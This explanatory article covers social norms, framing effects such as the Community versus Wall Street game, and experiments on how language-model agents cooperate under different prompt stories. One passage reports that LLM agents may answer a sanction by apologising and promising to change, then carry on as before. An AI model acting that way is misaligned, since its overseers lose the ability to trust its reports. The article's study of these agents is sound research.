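# Social norms and context framing as informal enforcement in multi-agent systems

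## What norms and frames are, and how they can enforce cooperation

A social norm is an informal rule that members of a group enforce through their reactions to one another rather than through the law. Familiar examples include queuing, tipping and returning favours. People who break a norm may face gossip, ridicule or exclusion, while those who follow it may gain praise or a good reputation. Economists, philosophers and psychologists study norms largely because they help explain why people cooperate when each would do better, at least financially, by letting the others down.

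Framing also affects cooperation. A frame is the way a situation is described to people, through its name, the story around it, the roles in it, or a preselected choice. Changing the frame can change behaviour even when everything people stand to gain or lose stays the same. Researchers study norms and frames in groups of people and, increasingly, in multi-agent systems, where several computer programs interact. Both norms and frames can contribute to informal enforcement, which is pressure to comply that comes from other group members, or from expectations about them, rather than from a formal authority.

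### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the problem comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

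Experimenters usually replace the prison terms with points, and call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". A common choice of numbers is this, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Any other numbers in the same order produce the same dilemma. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. If both cooperate, one who switches to defecting rises from 3 to 5, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Situations with this conflict between individual gain and joint gain, for any number of players,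 are called social dilemmas.

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of a game of this kind, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash commented that this did not make defection irrational in a single encounter. In a repeated game, a player can use each move to reward or punish the partner's earlier ones. Strangers who meet only once cannot do this, so their cooperation needs another explanation, and norms are one candidate.

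### Conventions and social norms

Some shared rules need little enforcement. Drivers keep left in some countries and right in others, and each driver wants to do what the others do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, which has at least two equilibria and in which the players mainly care about ending up in the same one. A convention is a shared solution to such a game. It is arbitrary because another solution would also have worked, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) attributes its influence on people to precedent.

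A social norm often requires people to act against their narrow interest. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of a 2006 book, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains why they comply anyway. On her account, a person who knows the rule prefers to follow it only if they believe that enough other people follow it in situations of this kind (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough other people think one ought to follow it (a *normative expectation*). Some people must also believe that others may punish a breach or reward compliance. Other people comply without that belief because they find it reasonable for others to expect compliance.

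The conditions separate norms from habits such as wearing a coat in winter, which people in Pittsburgh would keep doing even if everyone else stopped. Bicchieri separates norms from moral rules in the same way, noting that "everybody else was doing it" is a fair excuse for not paying one's dues but not for murder.

If norms are built out of expectations, a norm can exist even when nobody is seen to follow it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They would have had no reason to avoid this help if there were no norm of reciprocity. A norm based on expectations can also persist after people stop supporting it. In a study from the early 1970s, every landlord interviewed in Oregon was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed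 that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance. Wasteful or harmful norms can persist too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of corruption, which can continue even where it brings a society close to collapse.

### How a norm changes the game

Suppose that defecting against a cooperator carries a penalty of 4. The penalty may be the player's own guilt or shame, or it may come from other people, as a fine or a refusal to deal with the player again. It reduces the 5 in the table to 1 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. Let *p* be the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating earns 3 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, an average of 3*p*. Defecting now earns 1 whatever the other player does. So cooperating has the higher average payoff when *p* is above 1/3.

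Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because defecting from it lowers a player's payoff from 3 to 1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. The dilemma has become a coordination game, and the outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. This illustrates the central claim of Bicchieri's theory, that for players who care about a norm, the norm replaces the original game rather than solving it.

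The threshold depends on the size of the cost: for a cost *c*, it is 1/(*c* − 1). With a cost of 3, a player must think the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate, while with a cost of 6, 20% is enough. If the cost is 2 or less, no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice, because a defector gains at least that much by cheating a cooperator.

Bicchieri's own formula is slightly different, and less encouraging. It multiplies the victim's loss from a breach by a number *k*, which measures how sensitive a player is to the norm, and subtracts the result from that player's payoff. In the game above the victim loses 3, so cheating is worth 5 − 3*k*, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once *k* is above 2/3 for both players. A deduction of 4 corresponds to a *k* of 4/3. But the formula makes the same deduction from the victim's payoff, on the grounds that people who care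 about a norm also dislike being the victim of a violation. At that value of *k*, cooperating with a defector is worth −4 instead of 0, and the confidence players need that the other will cooperate before they do so themselves rises from 1/3 to 5/7.

Players rarely know whom they are facing. Bicchieri therefore describes the norm-follower as someone who starts with a guess about the chance of meeting another norm-follower and revises it after each encounter. That would explain why cooperation in repeated-game experiments often starts high and falls steeply once some players defect. Bicchieri offers this as an "as if" model that is useful for its predictions, and does not suggest that people actually calculate probabilities.

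### Frames, expectations and sanctions

Frames, expectations and sanctions can each bring about compliance. A frame signals which rule applies, and expectations make the rule worth following. Sanctions, the penalties and rewards that members give one another in response to conduct, discourage breaking the rule or encourage following it.

On framing, Bicchieri draws on research in cognitive psychology. People who meet a new situation compare it, quickly and mostly without noticing, with situations they remember. Once they have filed it under a familiar type, the behaviour that is normal for that type comes to mind as a default. A change of wording can therefore call up a different norm. Bicchieri's illustration is a pair of environmental appeals: posters on Italian beaches ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, while Swedish appeals speak of "our" environment. (This is an anecdote about what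 campaigners believe, with no measurement of litter behind it.)

A frame can enforce cooperation only where defecting already carries some cost, or where the description itself brings to mind a norm and the discomfort of breaking it. In the original dilemma, which has no such cost, a frame cannot make cooperating the better choice by raising expectations, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Where there is a cost, the effect can be large. In the game with a cost of 4, suppose that a friendly description raises *p* from 1/4 to 1/2. The value of cooperating rises from 0.75 to 1.5, while defecting is still worth 1. The players move from one equilibrium to the other and stay there because each would now lose by defecting. A shared description also lets onlookers agree on what counts as a breach, which they need to do before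 anyone can sanction it.

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 people that come close to showing how much each reason for following a rule matters. Each participant moved a circle across a screen past a red traffic light while their earnings fell. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green. Between 55 and 70 per cent waited, even though waiting cost them about half of their possible earnings, nobody was watching, and jumping the light hurt no one.

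Removing the traffic light hardly changed compliance. In an abstract version, with a grey area and a cross in place of the light, 59.7 per cent complied, against 57.8 per cent in the comparable traffic-light version. Calling something "the rule" therefore seems to have been enough to make most people comply, and the familiar traffic-light setting was probably not the reason they did.

Expectations about other people's compliance mattered more. The researchers asked another group of participants whether they would follow the rule depending on how many others did. If hardly anyone else followed it, 28.5 per cent said they would, compared with 56 per cent if nearly everyone did. About a fifth said they would comply at every level and about a third at none. Penalties worked only when they were likely. In a version where breaking the rule also cancelled a one-dollar donation to charity, 61 per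 cent complied with no penalty, 62 per cent with a one-in-ten chance of losing all their earnings from the task, and 78 per cent with a nine-in-ten chance.

These figures are strong evidence that people follow rules for reasons other than fear, but weaker evidence about norms themselves. An experimenter announced the rule and software imposed the penalty, so participants never had to confront each other. They also had no partner to cooperate with.

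Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition of a norm. Bicchieri treats them as optional. *NormGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can learn the rules of an unfamiliar community, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, "backed by observable sanctions". Outside the laboratory, sanctions can be hard to observe. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on how language models might learn norms, points out that people mostly sanction by silence, avoidance or withdrawn cooperation, without saying which rule was broken. It also notes that group enforcement can stabilise almost any rule, including rules that benefit nobody.

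### Artificial agents and what they have at stake

This section discusses two kinds of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more. A large language model (LLM) learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of human writing, and developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. It becomes an LLM agent when someone sets it to observe, decide and act repeatedly in an environment. In the systems that *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) considers, for example, each agent's prompt (the text the model works from) includes the agent's goal and the group's norms in ordinary language.

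A sanction can only influence an agent that has something to lose. A reinforcement-learning agent can lose reward, which the designer chooses and other agents' actions can raise or lower during training. What an LLM agent has to lose is less straightforward. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) distinguish two sources of stakes for such agents. Some stakes exist only in the prompt, as when an experimenter tells the agent to maximise its points. Others are "emulated", meaning that the model acts as though something mattered because it learned from the writing of people who cared about it. As evidence they cite an experiment by Bito and colleagues (2026), in which models voted in simulated meetings. Five of six models sided with the majority more often when the set-up gave them a social reason to, such as a named ballot or a vote that would count in a performance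 review.

An LLM agent usually receives the payoffs and the story around them as text in the same prompt, so an experimenter who rewrites the story has to take care not to change what the agent treats as the stakes. The agent's replies can also be unreliable. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may respond to a sanction by apologizing and promising to change, then carry on as before, so researchers should measure what agents do.

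### A definition that does not depend on beliefs

Bicchieri's theory explains norms by what people believe about other people's beliefs. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, object that this over-intellectualises everyday conformity. Most developmental psychologists think that children cannot attribute beliefs to others in the required way until they are about four and a half. Bicchieri's partial answer is that the beliefs need not be conscious. For example, a truthful person may not know whether their honesty depends on other people's until they find themselves among liars. This answer helps with adults but not much with language models, because nobody can say with confidence what a model believes, or whether it believes anything.

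Andrews and colleagues prefer to start from behaviour, and define a norm-like regularity as a pattern of conformity that a community maintains through its members' reactions. Their definition is deliberately generous. It takes in swarming Mormon crickets, which eat any neighbour that stops marching. Anagnou and Salge adapt it to artificial agents and tighten it. In their version a norm is a regularity in a community which the members maintain socially, and which is one of several that similar communities could have settled on. Social maintenance in turn requires that agents can affect one another, that each acts as if it had something at stake, and that others can reward or punish it through that stake. The definition yields three tests:

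1. Is there a regularity? The agents' behaviour should become more alike over time.
2. Does the regularity vanish when agents can no longer affect one another's stakes?
3. Do similar groups, or repeated runs of the same group, settle on different rules?

Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the one waterhole pass the first test but fail the second, because the landscape alone explains the pattern. High-frequency trading firms pass the first two tests but fail the third. They race to react to price changes faster than their rivals, and this race cut the round trip for a signal between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 and then to 8.5. The race passes the second test because it would stop if the firms could not affect one another's profits. It fails the third because every such market ends up as fast as technology allows. Sharecropping in India seems to pass all three.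 A survey of more than 300 villages found that nearly everyone in a village divided the harvest on the same terms, while the terms differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and size of holdings.

People who have internalised a norm may keep to it long after anyone enforces it. Anagnou and Salge still count such a case as passing the second test, provided that the same community once enforced the norm. An LLM that gives way to a unanimous but wrong majority does not pass. The "majority" in that experiment was a few lines of text that could not react, and the social pressure behind the habit acted on the people who wrote the training data, never on the models.

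The behavioural definition and Bicchieri's cover slightly different things. Bicchieri calls driving on the left a convention, but it can count as a norm for Anagnou and Salge, who do not ask whether a rule goes against anyone's interest. Conversely, the three tests would have trouble detecting the Ik's norm, which was visible only in the effort they made to avoid it. Bicchieri objected that purely behavioural definitions cannot distinguish a rule of fairness from the habit of brushing one's teeth. The second test largely answers this objection, but only if a researcher can switch off the agents' influence on one another. That is seldom possible in a village. It is fairly easy in a simulation, but Anagnou and Salge found that most published studies of LLM agents were not designed to run the second and third tests.

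## The Community Game and the Wall Street Game: what a label does to people

The best-known demonstration of framing in a social dilemma changed only the name of the game. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had people play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner for real money. Half knew it as the Community Game and half as the Wall Street Game.

The players were Stanford undergraduates and, in a second experiment held in Hebrew, Israeli fighter pilots. Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, report a gap of 34.6 percentage points in cooperation among 48 players. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* reports that the American students were more than twice as likely to cooperate under the Community name. If the two figures describe the same choices, fewer than 35 per cent cooperated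 in the Wall Street Game. The gap appeared in the first round in both countries and was roughly 30 to 40 points or a little more, according to *Paper – The name of the game* (2012), a reader's blog notes on the article. Cooperation then fell under both names as players responded to defection by defecting, but it stayed higher in the Community Game.

Liberman and colleagues also asked people who knew the players (residential assistants at Stanford, instructors in Israel) to predict who would cooperate in the first round. Their predictions did not match what the players did. They also underestimated the effect of the game's name. Even when the researchers drew attention to the name, it shifted forecasts by only 15 to 20 points, about half the real effect. With so few players, the study could have missed a modest link between reputation and choice, and being considerate in a dormitory is quite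 different from playing for money. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that selecting people with a reputation for cooperating is enough to create a cooperative group.

Playing seven rounds with one partner makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. A selfish player may cooperate early to keep the partner cooperating, and an early difference can last simply because partners copy each other. Most later experimenters used a single round.

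### Do labels change what people want or what they expect?

A game's name could affect behavior in two obvious ways. The word "community" might make people care more about their partner, which economists would call a change in preferences. Or it might only make them more confident that their partner will cooperate, which is a change in beliefs.

Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They first repeated the basic comparison in a one-round game, with "Stock Market Game" as the competitive name. Cooperation was 18.5 points higher under the Community name, in a study with 448 participants. They then tested two other versions of the game. In one, only one of the two players controlled their own move. In the other, the players moved in turn, so the second knew what the first had done. The effect of the name disappeared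 in both versions.

The earlier game, in which a player lost 4 by betraying a cooperator, shows why this points to beliefs. The threshold for cooperating was a 1/3 chance that the other player would cooperate, so a player who puts that chance at 0.25 in the Stock Market Game and 0.45 in the Community Game switches to cooperation without becoming any kinder. Since everyone has heard the same name, each player can expect others to make the same switch. Ellingsen and colleagues call social frames "coordination devices" for this reason.

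When the second player can see the first player's move, cooperating after cooperation earns them 3 and defecting earns 1. After defection, cooperating earns them 0 and defecting earns 1. The second player does best by copying the first, whatever the game is called, because they no longer have to guess what the first will do. The first player still has to guess how many people return cooperation, but a name could change that number only by changing what people want. If the Community name had created a desire to cooperate, second players should have returned cooperation more often under it.

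The sequential version does not fully rule out that the name changes preferences. Suppose it raises a player's guilt about betrayal from 2.5 to 5. In simultaneous play, the chance of the other cooperating at which the player is willing to cooperate then falls from 2/3 to 1/4, so a player who puts that chance at 0.45 switches to cooperating. As a second mover, the same player would return cooperation under both names, because any guilt above 2 is enough once the other has cooperated. But for second movers as a group to show no effect, the name must have raised hardly anyone's guilt from below 2 to above it, which seems unlikely in a varied group of people. A change in preferences also fits badly with the version in which only one player had control, where stronger guilt should still have raised cooperation, unless people feel guilty only towards partners who had a choice themselves.

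A simpler test is the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) ran three large experiments of this kind in *Do people care about social context?* and found that social framing did not affect giving. They reasoned that with only one decision-maker, a frame could work only through preferences, so the lack of an effect supports the view that names mainly change beliefs.

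A name can raise cooperation by changing players' beliefs about what others will do only if many players are conditional cooperators, people who cooperate if they expect enough others to. As the previous section showed, no amount of trust makes cooperation worthwhile for someone who loses nothing by cheating. Conditional cooperators do seem to be common. When Bernold and colleagues asked participants how much they would contribute to a group fund for each possible average contribution by the others, between 60 and 77 per cent, depending on the name of the game, answered as conditional cooperators would.

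### What people think others expect of them

A dictator has nobody's move to predict, but may still care about what the recipient is hoping for. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, built a theory on this point. They distinguish first-order beliefs, about what others will do, from second-order beliefs, about what others believe. (A second-order belief concerns what others predict a player will do, whereas Bicchieri's normative expectations concern what others think one ought to do.)

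They illustrate this with a dictator who has $1,000 to divide and feels guilty about giving less than the recipient expects. The dictator may think the recipient expects half if the game is called "let's split a grand", but only small change if it is called "the German tipping game". The gift therefore differs greatly, even though the dictator's character is the same and nobody else's behaviour is uncertain. On this theory a dictator game does not cleanly isolate preferences, because its name can still act through second-order beliefs, here the dictator's beliefs about what the recipient expects. If anything, this makes the null result of Dreber and colleagues more informative, because their frames apparently did not change giving through these beliefs either.

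Dufwenberg and colleagues put the idea into a public goods game, in which players can pay into a common fund that is multiplied and shared equally. They used groups of three. Each player had 20 tokens, and the fund grew by half before the players shared it, so a token paid in brought every player, including the one who gave it, half a token. Giving a token away therefore cost a player half a token. For a player who dislikes letting others down, the payoff is

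earnings − *γ* × (what the others expect the player to give − what the player gives),

where the second part counts only if the player gives less than expected, and *γ* measures how strongly the player feels guilt. Each token held back saves half a token and costs *γ* in guilt. If *γ* is below ½, the player gives nothing. If it is above ½, the player gives exactly what the others expect. Someone with a *γ* of 0.8 who believes the others expect 8 tokens will give 8, and if a different name brings the supposed expectation down to 4, will give 4.

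The researchers also considered a reciprocity model, in which people reward kindness and punish unkindness. In this model, a player gives only if they care enough about returning kindness and believe the others are giving more than half of their tokens on average. Names can thus affect cooperation through first-order beliefs, second-order beliefs or both.

They tested this on 255 people in Bonn. Some read about "the experiment" and others about "the community experiment". Separately, some could give tokens to the fund while others could take tokens from it, with equivalent payoffs. After deciding, each participant guessed what the others had contributed and what the others had guessed, and earned €20 for each exactly correct answer. Among participants who should give according to the two models, contributions rose with both kinds of belief, as predicted. But nearly a third of participants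 contributed nothing despite believing that others expected something of them. Some of the link between beliefs and contributions may also run the other way, since people who had just kept their tokens may have preferred to think that everybody else had done so.

Surprisingly, the word "community" lowered both contributions and what people thought others expected of them. Dufwenberg and colleagues offered only one explanation, that different groups of people may associate the same word with different experiences.

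### Words that describe the act

Other researchers think the beliefs account gives too little weight to language. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, argue that people care about how an action is described as well as what it earns, especially when it is described in moral terms. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the responder turns the offer down, neither gets anything. Responders turned down more low offers when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another example, one person chose between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. Participants tended to choose the equal division when it was labelled "more fair", and the larger total when it was labelled "more generous". Nobody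 else's choice affected the result, so expectations about other people's behaviour cannot explain the difference.

The evidence from dictator games is also less uniform than Dreber and colleagues' results suggest. *The power of moral words* (2019) found that morally loaded language changes giving in an extreme version of the game. *Investigating Dishonesty* cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which dictators behaved differently when the instructions described the game in terms of taxes, a framing meant to bring out the norms of American political parties. The largest dataset is in Flage's *Taking games* (2024), which pooled 7,262 decisions from 39 experiments and found that dictators leave recipients with more when they have to take the money than when they have to give it. But that is a different sort of frame, because it changes who holds the money at the start and perhaps whose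 money it seems to be.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because they have mostly studied different labels. "Community Game" names the whole situation and suggests what behaviour to expect in it. "Fair" or "reject" describes the player's own act, and a person can dislike doing something called unfair whatever anyone else does. *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021) compared the options "I cooperate" and "I cheat" with plain "A" and "B". The moral labels increased cooperation and made players more willing to pay to punish a partner. Labels that describe the player's act can therefore strengthen enforcement as well as compliance.

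Labels can also help people excuse bad behaviour. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024), which argues that wording affects behaviour through emotions and norms, cites an experiment in which people who score highly on honesty and humility became willing to accept a bribe once it was presented as an act of cooperation. In another experiment, recipients in a dictator game could choose the wording of the dictator's description of the game. They favoured wording likely to earn them more, which suggests that people have some idea of how framing affects others when their own money depends on it.

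### A mixed record

Bernold and colleagues collected eleven experiments that compared names for a social dilemma, which helps us judge how reliable the original effect is. A positive gap in the table means that people cooperated or contributed more under the first name.

| Year | Names compared | Group size | People | Gap in points | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Community, Wall Street | 2 | Not reported | Positive | Not reported |
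| 2004 | Community, Wall Street | 2 | 48 | +34.6 | Significant at 1% |
| 2004 | Community, no special name | 10 | 40 | +20.7 | Narrowly missed 5% |
| 2009 | Community, Stock Exchange | 4 | 93 | −0.5 | Not reported |
| 2011 | Community, no special name | 3 | 117 | Negative | Not significant |
| 2012 | Community, Stock Market | 2 | 448 | +18.5 | Significant at 1% |
| 2014 | Contribution, no special name | 2 | 204 | Positive | Not significant |
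| 2014 | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | 4 | 528 | +8.7 | Narrowly missed 5% |
| 2015 | Community, Banker | 2 | 52 | −8.9 | Not reported |
| 2018 | Tax Avoidance, no special name | 4 | 95 | −2 | Not significant |
| 2020 | Community, Stock Exchange | 2 | 204 | +10.7 | Not reported |

Only two of the eleven have a clearly significant result. Not all the negative results count against the idea that names matter. A slight fall in contributions under the name "Tax Avoidance" would be consistent with it, and a gap of −0.5 is effectively zero. The 2011 entry is the published version of the Bonn experiment and includes only the participants who gave tokens.

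Sample size explains some of the variation. With 24 players under each name, chance alone can shift the gap in a single round by about 27 points in either direction, so a first study with 48 players could easily have overstated the effect. If all 448 participants in the 2012 study belonged to the comparison of names, chance could shift the gap by about 9 points. Four of the two-player experiments compare "Community" with a name from finance and give a numerical gap. Weighted by number of participants, the average gap is about 15.5 points, or 11 without the study by Ellingsen and colleagues. The average is rough because the experiments are rather different, but an effect of 10 to 20 points in two-player games seems a better guess than 35.

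The size of the effect also depends on which descriptions are compared. Most of the null results come from experiments that compared one name with no special name. "Community" and "Wall Street" shift cooperation in opposite directions, so comparing either one with a neutral description should show a smaller gap, which takes more participants to detect.

Bernold and colleagues also note that names have weaker effects in larger groups. One possible reason is that a prisoner's dilemma offers only two options, so a small rise in confidence can move a player from complete defection to complete cooperation. In most public goods games, a player can contribute any amount, so the same rise may add only a token or two.

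### When the gap appears late

Bernold and colleagues ran an experiment with 188 people at ETH Zürich in 2013. They called the game the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or just "the Game". Groups of four played a public goods game in which each player had 20 points and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each group member. Participants first made a single decision and later played ten rounds, with new groups each time and feedback after every round.

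The names made no significant difference in the single decision. Average contributions were 11.2 points in the Community Game and 11.5 in the Wall Street Game, and people's beliefs about others hardly differed either. When participants said what they would give for each possible contribution by the others, those in the Wall Street Game were more generous than those in the Community Game.

First-round contributions were again similar under all four names, but a gap opened over the ten rounds. Contributions in the Wall Street Game fell from 10.5 points to 4.6 and averaged 7.4, compared with averages of 11.2 in the Community Game and 8.3 under the neutral name. Most of the difference came from people whom an earlier test had classed as prosocial for giving weight to a stranger's earnings when dividing money. Between the first and last rounds, their contributions fell from 76 to 67 per cent of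 their points in the Community Game and from 49 to 29 per cent in the Wall Street Game. More selfish participants reduced their contributions under every name.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a name coordinates people's first guesses. If it did, the gap should be widest at the start, when players have nothing else to go on. That seems to have been the case at Stanford. Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community name encouraged prosocial people to act on the preferences they already had, regardless of what others did. This would be a third possibility, in which the name changes how much weight people give to their preferences and initial beliefs without changing either.

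The evidence for a label effect is not strong. Each name had only two sessions, and people met repeatedly within a session, so a few early free-riders could have lowered contributions from a large share of the Wall Street players. On average, participants expected contributions of 11.9 points in the Community Game and 9.0 in the Wall Street Game, but by the later rounds their beliefs also reflected what they had seen. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate any effect of the name on beliefs from the effect of watching others give less.

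### When Wall Street is the friendlier name

Another experiment found the opposite of the original result. Cartwright and Drouvelis (2020), in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership*, studied a repeated social dilemma in which one person contributed before the others. They varied the game's name and whether the instructions called the players "leaders" and "followers" or "first movers" and "second movers". Contributions were significantly higher in the Wall Street Game, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' first-order and second-order beliefs.

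Their later paper, *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (2024), reports two studies. Contributions were lowest when the game was named "Community" and the instructions used the term "first mover". The people who moved first gave less in that condition, and those who moved after them also gave less. So the effect of the game's name depended on what the instructions called the players.

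This result counts against the idea that the word "community" simply makes people kinder. It fits more easily with an effect on beliefs, since a friendly word may not make people more optimistic about strangers. A leader who expects plenty of goodwill from a community might even feel less need to set an example, though this is speculation.

The same name can suggest different things to different people. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* points out that "community game" is ambiguous, because it fits many situations with different rules. The Orma of Kenya, by contrast, recognised a public goods game without prompting and called it a *harambee* game, after a local institution in which people contribute to projects for the good of the group. The effect of a game's description can also differ between neighbouring populations. Walkowitz and Goerg (2007), in *The Janus Face of Cooperation*,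 described the same dilemma in terms of either the benefits players could bring each other or the harm they could do. Palestinian participants cooperated substantially more under the positive description, while Israeli participants behaved the same under both.

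## The same game told differently to language models

Unlike people, who bring their own associations to a renamed game, a language model has only its training and its prompt. This makes framing easy to study, because an experimenter can change a sentence, keep every number the same and run the game hundreds of times. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model may follow a background sentence as if it were an instruction.

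### Partners, allies and competitors

In *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024) had two copies of the same OpenAI model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy earned 20 cents a round if both cooperated and 8 cents if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 28 cents and the other got nothing. One copy moved first, and the other saw that move before choosing. Both were told there would be ten rounds.

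The researchers described this game in three ways, with 200 pairs for each. The neutral prompt described the model only as "together with another participant". In the joint-enemy prompt, cooperating helped to deter an enemy, while a defector was protected without contributing. The competition prompt described two rival sellers, who could keep prices high together or undercut each other. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices. The last column comes from an earlier experiment in which people played the game only once.

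| Frame | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.0 | 99.5 | 74.3 |
| Joint enemy | 86.0 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| Competition | 76.6 | 41.2 | 57.3 |

The competition story lowered cooperation by 58 points in GPT-4, 20 points in GPT-3.5 and 17 points in people. The joint-enemy story lowered it in both models but had no significant effect on people. Engel and colleagues had expected the two models to respond alike, but the competition story affected GPT-4 more, even though a more capable model might seem more likely to base its choices on the payoffs.

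The averages don't show that the two models diverged over the course of the competition game. In the first round, both cooperated between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. By the last round, GPT-3.5 had risen to between 80 and 90 per cent, while GPT-4 had fallen to between 30 and 40. Much of GPT-4's extra sensitivity to framing therefore developed during play, after the copies had seen each other's moves. The first round is also the fairer comparison with people who played once. In that round, GPT-4's gap between the neutral and competition frames was still more than 20 points, but it may not have been much larger than the human gap.

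The three prompts differ in their final questions as well as their stories. In the neutral and joint-enemy versions, the final question is how many cents the model gives to the other player, which seems to invite generosity. In the competition version, it is which option the model chooses. Nobody knows how much of the gap this difference explains.

A bigger problem is that cooperating in a market can mean colluding. The competition prompt told the models that if both cooperated they would "successfully exploit customers" and share the monopoly profit, so a model that defected was declining to join a cartel. Engel and colleagues tested seven further stories, and their results suggest that what cooperation means matters a great deal. In one story, two firms bid for a government contract, and cooperating meant agreeing on a high price beforehand. GPT-4 cooperated about 37 per cent of the time.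 In another, two countries had armies, and cooperating meant staying at home while defecting meant invading. GPT-4 cooperated about 99 per cent of the time in this war story. That figure is calculated, because the researchers report the war story only as part of a 59.2 per cent average with the competition story (41.2 per cent) and the procurement story (37.2 per cent), which leaves 3 × 59.2 − 41.2 − 37.2 for war.

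GPT-4 therefore cooperated almost every time when the alternative was an invasion, and about 40 per cent of the time when the alternative was honest competition. Conflict in the story was evidently not enough to make it defect. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 55 per cent of the time in the war story, well below its rate in the competition story. A designer who wanted agents to serve the public might be pleased with GPT-4's low cooperation rate in the competition story, although it counts as a failure under the payoff table.

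### When the partner is a person

In August 2023 the same researchers paired GPT-4 with people in Cologne. GPT-4 moved first, and each side knew what the other was. Under the neutral frame, cooperation was about 52 per cent in these mixed pairs, compared with 99.5 per cent between two copies of GPT-4. The frames also had a weaker effect and ranked differently by how much cooperation they produced. GPT-4 cooperated most under the joint-enemy story, about 16 points more than under the neutral one, and the competition story made no significant difference. The people's choices did not vary significantly with the frame.

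Engel and colleagues suggest that being paired with a different kind of player is a strong enough frame to outweigh the others. The players' behaviour offers a simpler explanation for part of the result. Between 32 and 44 per cent of the people defected in the first round, depending on the story, and GPT-4 punished them by defecting in turn. It reacted much more strongly to a defection by a person than to one by another copy of itself. A partner's defection is better evidence of what that partner is like than any story.

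Many participants seem not to have expected this. Under the neutral frame, those who cooperated in the first round earned an average of 169 cents over the game, while those who defected earned 102. The difference was smaller under the joint-enemy story, where cooperators averaged 176 cents and defectors 160.

### How far the results carry over to newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations out of date, and later models differ widely in their baseline levels of cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models the same neutral description of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the options labelled J and F. The models played one another and simple programs, such as one that always defects. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent in Claude Opus 4.6.

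Cooperation rates rose across generations in some model families and fell in others. The rate for OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 per cent to 38.5 and then to 6.3, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent to 28.5 and then to 56.8. Models with similar average rates could also behave quite differently. In the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro always defected, after cooperating in more than half of its earlier choices.

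A frame that raises one model's cooperation by 20 points might therefore have no effect on its successor, or have room for a much larger one. Three newer studies test framing in such models directly, though each changes the prompt in a different way.

### Numbers inside a story

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 1,535 short scenarios about risks from AI. The risks come from a public catalogue, and GPT-5.1 wrote them up as two-player games. In a typical scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The text describes the four possible outcomes and makes clear which is best and worst for each side. The model being tested answers for both players.

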